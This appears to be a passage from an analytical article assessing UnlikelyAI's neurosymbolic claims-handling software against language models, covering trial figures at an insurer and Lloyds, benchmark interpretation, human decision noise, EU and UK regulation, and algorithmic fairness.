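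UnlikelyAI might well win such a test. If the language model really gets 520 of 1,000 yes-or-no claims right, it could match 396 out of 400 only by getting 124 of the other 600 right, which is much worse than tossing a coin. But 52% is a strangely bad score on yes-or-no claims. Always giving the more common verdict would be right at least half the time, and a model with the policy in front of it should do much better. Perhaps the models could also answer "don't know" and the testers counted that as an error, or perhaps nobody put much effort into instructing them. The companies would need to publish the set-up before anyone could tell.

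Amazon's results show why this matters. An and colleagues also had language models judge the answers directly, without any logic:

| Method | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's system, three translations must agree | 179 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's system, one translation | 344 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language model judges three times | 396 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 7.3% |

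In the third row, all three judgments had to agree. Amazon's full system made by far the fewest wrong approvals, mainly because it approved so few answers. With one translation, Amazon's system approved roughly as many answers as the three language-model judgments, and its approvals were no more reliable. The full system's 5.6% is somewhat better than the language models' rates, but with only ten errors the difference could easily be chance.

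This does not show what would happen at SBS, where people can correct the policy first. Amazon's system also produces logical rules that an auditor can inspect, which none of the language-model judges do. But a neurosymbolic system can look much more accurate than a language model when the main difference is that it declines to answer more often.

### The company's evidence against LLMs

The June announcement included three more findings against LLMs. UnlikelyAI gave identical claims to several models, including DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama, and the share they marked as "covered" ranged from 8% to 46%. At least one model was badly wrong, because whatever the correct share was, one of those two figures must be off by at least 19 percentage points. An insurer that picked a model without testing it could refuse or pay many claims by mistake.

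UnlikelyAI presented the spread as evidence of "inconsistent outcomes", but differences between models don't show that any one model is inconsistent. An insurer would normally use one model for everybody, so two customers with identical claims would not get different answers merely because another model would have decided differently.

The company's other, more relevant finding is that the same model gave a different answer to the same claim about one time in ten. That would be unacceptable if the insurer acted on the first answer. The announcement didn't specify whether the testers had turned off random selection, the main source of such variation. Even with random selection on, an insurer could run each claim twice and send those with different answers to staff, which on these figures would be about 100 claims in 1,000. This would reduce the inconsistency, but the model might still be consistently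 wrong about some of the other 900.

The announcement also cited OpenAI's "own analysis" as showing that GPT-4.5 gives incorrect or misleading responses to "up to 37% of factual questions". The figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which reports a hallucination rate of 37.1% on a test called SimpleQA. SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, such as the exact date on which Carrie Underwood's album "Cry Pretty" was certified Gold. Wei and colleagues designed it to be difficult, and kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The test therefore does not measure how often a model gets factual questions wrong in general.

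SimpleQA is even less of a guide to insurance claims because, like the Artificial Analysis benchmark, it tests recall. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that the company tested its models without letting them browse the web, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a corrected version of the test, doesn't allow tools either. Neither test measures how often a model misreads a document it has been given.

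The result does support a different criticism, that GPT-4.5 almost never declined to answer, even on questions that its developer had chosen for their difficulty. It answered 62.5% of them correctly and about 37% incorrectly, so it declined fewer than 1%. UnlikelyAI, whose own system abstains on most claims, could have used this to argue for abstention without suggesting that an insurer should expect 37% of decisions to be wrong.

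### How consistent are human staff?

Inconsistency would be a stronger argument against language models if insurance staff were consistent themselves. In their 2021 book *Noise*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein describe an experiment at an insurance company, which they call a "noise audit". Specialists valued the same cases separately, and the researchers divided the difference between each pair of valuations by the pair's average. If one claims adjuster would pay £800 and another £1,240, for example, the difference is £440, the average is £1,020, and the result is 43%.

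That was in fact the median for the company's claims adjusters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). For underwriters, who set the price of insurance, it was 55%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected, the median answer was 10%. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said the underwriting cases were routine and realistic, though they concerned insuring financial firms against fraud, not something like a stolen bicycle.

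One can't compare 43% directly with UnlikelyAI's figures, because the adjusters chose amounts of money and the models chose between verdicts. The audit also measured differences between people, which correspond to differences between models. A model changing its answer from one run to the next corresponds to what the book calls "occasion noise", when the same person judges the same case differently at another time. The book reports occasion noise among radiologists and fingerprint examiners.

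Still, the audit weakens the argument that insurers should reject language models because they sometimes treat identical claims differently. Human adjusters do that too, and a single model may well be more consistent than a large team. The audit also gives insurers a good reason to want fixed rules, which would remove much of the variation among both people and models, at least once the facts have been entered.

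Disagreement between handlers also makes the 99% figure harder to interpret. If a single handler decided the right answer to each of SBS's test claims, another might have decided some of them differently. A system that agrees with one handler 99% of the time may have handled only claims on which everyone would agree, or it may have learned that handler's habits. SBS could find out by having two handlers decide each test claim independently, and could publish how often they agree.

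## The Lloyds test and what regulators require

UnlikelyAI's other public trial was at Lloyds Banking Group, which announced in July 2025 that it was testing the software in its "innovation sandbox". The trial was a proof of concept, an early test of whether an idea works, and Lloyds planned to use the software alongside its existing AI, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Partners With UnlikelyAI To Test Groundbreaking AI Technology* (2025). According to TechInformed, the bank gave no timeline for wider use.

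UnlikelyAI later told TechRound that its system had reached 94.9% accuracy and 98.1% precision on "a regulated financial task" for Lloyds, compared with 70.3% for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the comparison took place after the announcement. Lloyds does not appear to have published any figures of its own.

In the original announcement, before there were any results to judge, Ranil Boteju, then Lloyds' chief data and analytics officer, said that UnlikelyAI's approach "will allow us" to test innovative new features. QA Financial later quoted him as saying that it "allowed us to test innovative new features", which makes it look as though Lloyds has given a verdict.

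### What the percentages could mean

UnlikelyAI does not appear to have published what the task was, how many cases it included, who decided the right answers, or what instructions and documents GPT-5 received. It is also unclear whether the 70.3% is accuracy or precision. If it is accuracy, GPT-5 got 703 of every 1,000 cases right and UnlikelyAI's system got 949.

That leaves 51 cases in 1,000 that UnlikelyAI's system did not get right. How bad they are depends on whether it could abstain, and there are at least two ways to make the company's figures fit together:

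| Out of 1,000 cases | The system answered every case | The system could abstain, and abstentions lowered its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 949 | 949 |
| Wrong answers | 51 | 18 |
| Passed to staff | 0 | 33 |

In the first column, "precision" has its usual meaning and describes only one label. Suppose the task was to decide which customers qualify for a product. If the system labelled 474 people "qualifies" and was wrong about nine, its precision would be 98.1%. The other 42 errors would be people it wrongly turned away, about 8% of its refusals.

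In the second column, "precision" means the share of definite answers that were right, which is apparently how UnlikelyAI used the word at SBS. The system would have answered 967 cases and got 18 wrong, which is a much better result for a bank. It would also have decided nearly 97% of cases, compared with 40% to 50% at SBS, so the Lloyds task would presumably have been much easier or more tightly defined. Alternatively, the company may have left abstentions out of both percentages, in which case nobody outside it can tell how many cases the system decided.

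Even with only 100 test cases, a gap of almost 25 percentage points between the two systems is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the set-up could easily have caused it, for example if UnlikelyAI's system had carefully checked rules to work from and GPT-5 had a long document and a one-line instruction. The problem of unequal coverage from the SBS pilot may apply here too.

GPT-5 is also out of date. OpenAI has since released several successors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and a bank can't tell from the old result how they would do. They might still do worse than UnlikelyAI's system, particularly since it can use newer models too. UnlikelyAI already has the test cases, so it could run the comparison again and publish the details.

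### How Lloyds uses language models

When Lloyds announced the trial, Tunstall-Pedoe said that "fundamental problems" had kept financial firms from using LLMs safely with customers, and that he had founded UnlikelyAI to solve them, Finextra reported. Four months later, Lloyds announced an AI assistant for the more than 21 million customers who use its app.

The assistant is meant to answer questions about spending, saving and investing, and to refer customers to staff when necessary. According to the bank's press release, published by FF News as *Lloyds Banking Group Unveils UK’s First Multi-Feature AI-Powered Financial Assistant*, it can turn a question about a customer's transactions into code, so that ordinary software does the calculation. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reported that about 7,000 employees were testing it at the time. Retail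 Banker International reported that the public release would come in early 2026, but at the end of January the bank promised only a full rollout sometime that year.

ZenML's *Building an Agentic Financial Guidance Chatbot from Deterministic Foundations* (2026) summarizes a talk in which a member of the bank's Conversational Banking Lab explained why such projects take so long. The lab was building a chatbot on Google's Gemini model to teach beginners about investing, and at first it let Gemini answer general questions from its training. The team could ask the same question three times and get a right answer, a wrong answer and "I can't answer that".

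The team therefore wrote and reviewed all the information the chatbot would give customers, and left Gemini to manage the conversation. This also made hallucinations easier to detect, because the detection software compares each answer with a source. When Gemini answered from memory, there was no source, so the software flagged many answers that may have been correct.

Lloyds added several other safeguards. Software screens incoming messages for attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and rewrites both the customer's question and the draft answer. Staff review conversations afterwards and have a procedure for putting mistakes right. The chatbot is also not allowed to give regulated financial advice, such as which investments a particular customer should buy. After the launch date slipped repeatedly, the team said the chatbot would launch "when it's ready".

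Lloyds's experience partly supports Tunstall-Pedoe. The bank had run a conventional chatbot since 2015, with about 100 people working on it, and still had serious trouble with a language model's inconsistency. But it solved this by restricting the topics and controlling the source material, and the talk's summary mentions no symbolic engine for checking the answers. The speaker also rejected perfection as a standard, because human staff make mistakes too and the bank has procedures for catching them.

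By July 2026, some customers were getting investment guidance from AI. Financial Planning Today (2026) reported that a version of a service called InvestAI was running in the app of Scottish Widows, the group's pensions and insurance business. It is unclear whether this is the same chatbot.

Other firms have also gone ahead. Starling, a British digital bank, has a conversational assistant and planned to add new tools to it every week, according to Faridi (2026), in *UK's Digital Bank Starling Launches AI Tools To Improve Financial Management*. Recamara (2026) reported in *UK's biggest financial groups are racing to deploy AI* that the insurer Aviva offers home insurance quotes through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026) describes a start-up that uses GPT-4.1 and small versions of GPT-5.4 to handle banks' customer support, including fraud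 and blocked payments. The start-up advertises 98% customer satisfaction, but this does not measure whether its answers are correct.

So these problems no longer keep LLMs away from customers in finance. It is harder to say whether the firms are using them safely, because customer numbers and satisfaction scores don't measure how often the assistants mislead people.

Tunstall-Pedoe's argument is stronger when applied to decisions. In late 2025, Boteju told The Stack, a technology news site, that Lloyds had 50 live uses of generative AI, but that "we're not using [generative AI] to actually make decisions". He said traditional models and machine learning had worked much better for quantitative work. Those methods also make statistical guesses and are sometimes wrong, so Lloyds is willing to rely on some software that makes errors, despite its caution about LLMs.

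Lloyds estimates that generative AI delivered about £50 million in value in 2025 and expects more than £100 million in additional value in 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). Many of its examples are for internal use. Athena, a search tool that 20,000 employees use to answer customers' questions, has cut their search times by an average of 66%. A human resources assistant resolves about 90% of queries correctly on the first attempt. That is lower than the 94.9% UnlikelyAI reports, but Lloyds still counts it as a success, presumably because a wrong answer about annual leave is easy to fix.

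The bank did not explain how it calculated the £50 million, and the amount is small for a group that made £4.3 billion before tax in the first half of 2026. Recamara points out that Lloyds has not attributed its financial results to AI. PYMNTS's *Lloyds Banking Group Mobilizes 800 AI Models to Slash Costs* (2026) reports 800 AI models, far more than Boteju's 50, but many of them may have nothing to do with language.

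### What European law requires

UnlikelyAI presents regulation as a reason to buy its product. In its profile of the company, The Innovator wrote that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent, explainable and auditable, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

The figures for those fines are wrong. Under the Act, a firm that breaches its duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The highest fines, €35 million or 7%, are for practices that the Act bans. The mistake is easy to make because the European Commission proposed €20 million or 4% in its 2021 draft, and those are also the maximum fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

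The Act's list of high-risk uses includes two from finance and insurance: assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Ordinary claims handling is not on the list, so SBS's claims for stolen bicycles and broken phones would fall outside it even if SBS worked in the EU. The Act generally applies to British firms only when they supply a system in the EU or people use its output there. The Lloyds task might be on the list if it involved deciding who could have a loan.

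For listed uses, the Act requires consistent performance throughout the system's life and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. It sets no minimum percentage for accuracy. The system must automatically keep logs, and the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

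The GDPR already applies and can cover insurance claims. It generally forbids firms from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If a firm relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

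A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

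This ruling is awkward for an LLM-only system, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. But a firm can test the decision without relying on those reasons. If the system refuses a loan to someone who earns €20,000, the firm can change only the income, to €25,000, and run the system again, several times if the output varies. If the refusals turn into approvals, the firm knows that income affected the decision. This works well for a form with ten boxes, but less well for a two-page letter, which has far too many details to change one by one. If the system uses written rules, the firm can find the reason for a refusal by reading the rule that was applied.

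### What British law requires

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks and insurers treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and named senior managers are responsible for their parts of the business. Insurers must also handle claims promptly and fairly and not reject them unreasonably. These duties are the same whether a claims handler, a language model or a rule-based program makes the decision.

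The FCA has also run its own tests of LLMs for guiding consumers. In its research note, the FCA describes the work as a contribution to debate and sets no expectations for how firms should manage AI. QA Financial reported that the FCA's AI Live Testing programme helps firms, including Barclays and UBS, test systems in real conditions.

Britain relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Firms can now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, such as the medical records in a travel insurance claim. Firms must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The law treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement".

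### Does the law require a symbolic system?

None of these rules requires symbolic software. The AI Act's definition of AI covers both machine learning and systems that reason from encoded knowledge, and the Act favors neither. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as a spreadsheet. UnlikelyAI's system would be covered because it includes a neural network.

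A firm could therefore use an LLM-only system and still comply if it tested the system thoroughly, kept good records and had people review the decisions. But a handler who approves 400 verdicts in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, and a regulator might doubt that this is meaningful involvement. Tunstall-Pedoe argues that if the handler instead rereads every policy and letter, most of the savings disappear.

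The best legal argument for UnlikelyAI is that its audit trail makes this review cheaper and gives a customer something specific to contest. But this is an advantage in cost and convenience, and a firm could get some of it by having a language model quote the relevant clause and the customer's words next to each verdict. The firm would still have to test whether those quotations explain the verdicts.

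### Reliable and still unfair

Compliance and accuracy are also only part of what makes AI trustworthy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. UnlikelyAI's case concerns mainly reliability, accountability and explanation:

| NIST's characteristic | What UnlikelyAI's design offers | What it leaves open |
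|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The program applies the same rules every time | Whether the rules and the recorded facts are right |
| Safe | The system can pass doubtful cases to staff | How much harm its remaining errors do |
| Secure and resilient | A customer's letter can't change the rules | Whether a letter can trick the language model into recording a false fact |
| Accountable and transparent | An audit trail for every decision | Who answers for a mistake, and who compensates the customer |
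| Explainable and interpretable | The conditions that produced the verdict | Why the language model read the letter as it did |
| Privacy-enhanced | Nothing specific | Who sees customers' data and how long they keep it |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Rules that people can inspect | Whether those rules treat different groups fairly |

The last row matters most for a company that sells consistency, because a program can apply an unfair rule consistently. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has lived at the same address for less than three years, and that this excludes 10% of homeowners and 50% of private renters, including many renters who would have repaid. A program applying this rule could be 100% accurate, measured against the lender's own rule, while giving the same answer every time and correctly recording the reason for each refusal.

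Explicit rules help here because anyone who reads this rule can ask whether it is justified, and the lender can remove it quickly. A similar bias inside a neural network would be much harder to locate. Even with explicit rules, though, no single audit trail would reveal the problem. The lender would have to compare refusals across groups and find out how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

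The language model can introduce unfairness of its own before the rules are applied. Suppose 5% of an insurer's customers write in a second language, and the model misreads 10% of their letters but only 0.5% of everyone else's. Its overall error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 0.5%, or just under 1%, so the insurer could truthfully report 99% accuracy even though the model misreads these customers' letters 20 times as often as the rest. To find this, the insurer would have to measure accuracy for each group separately.
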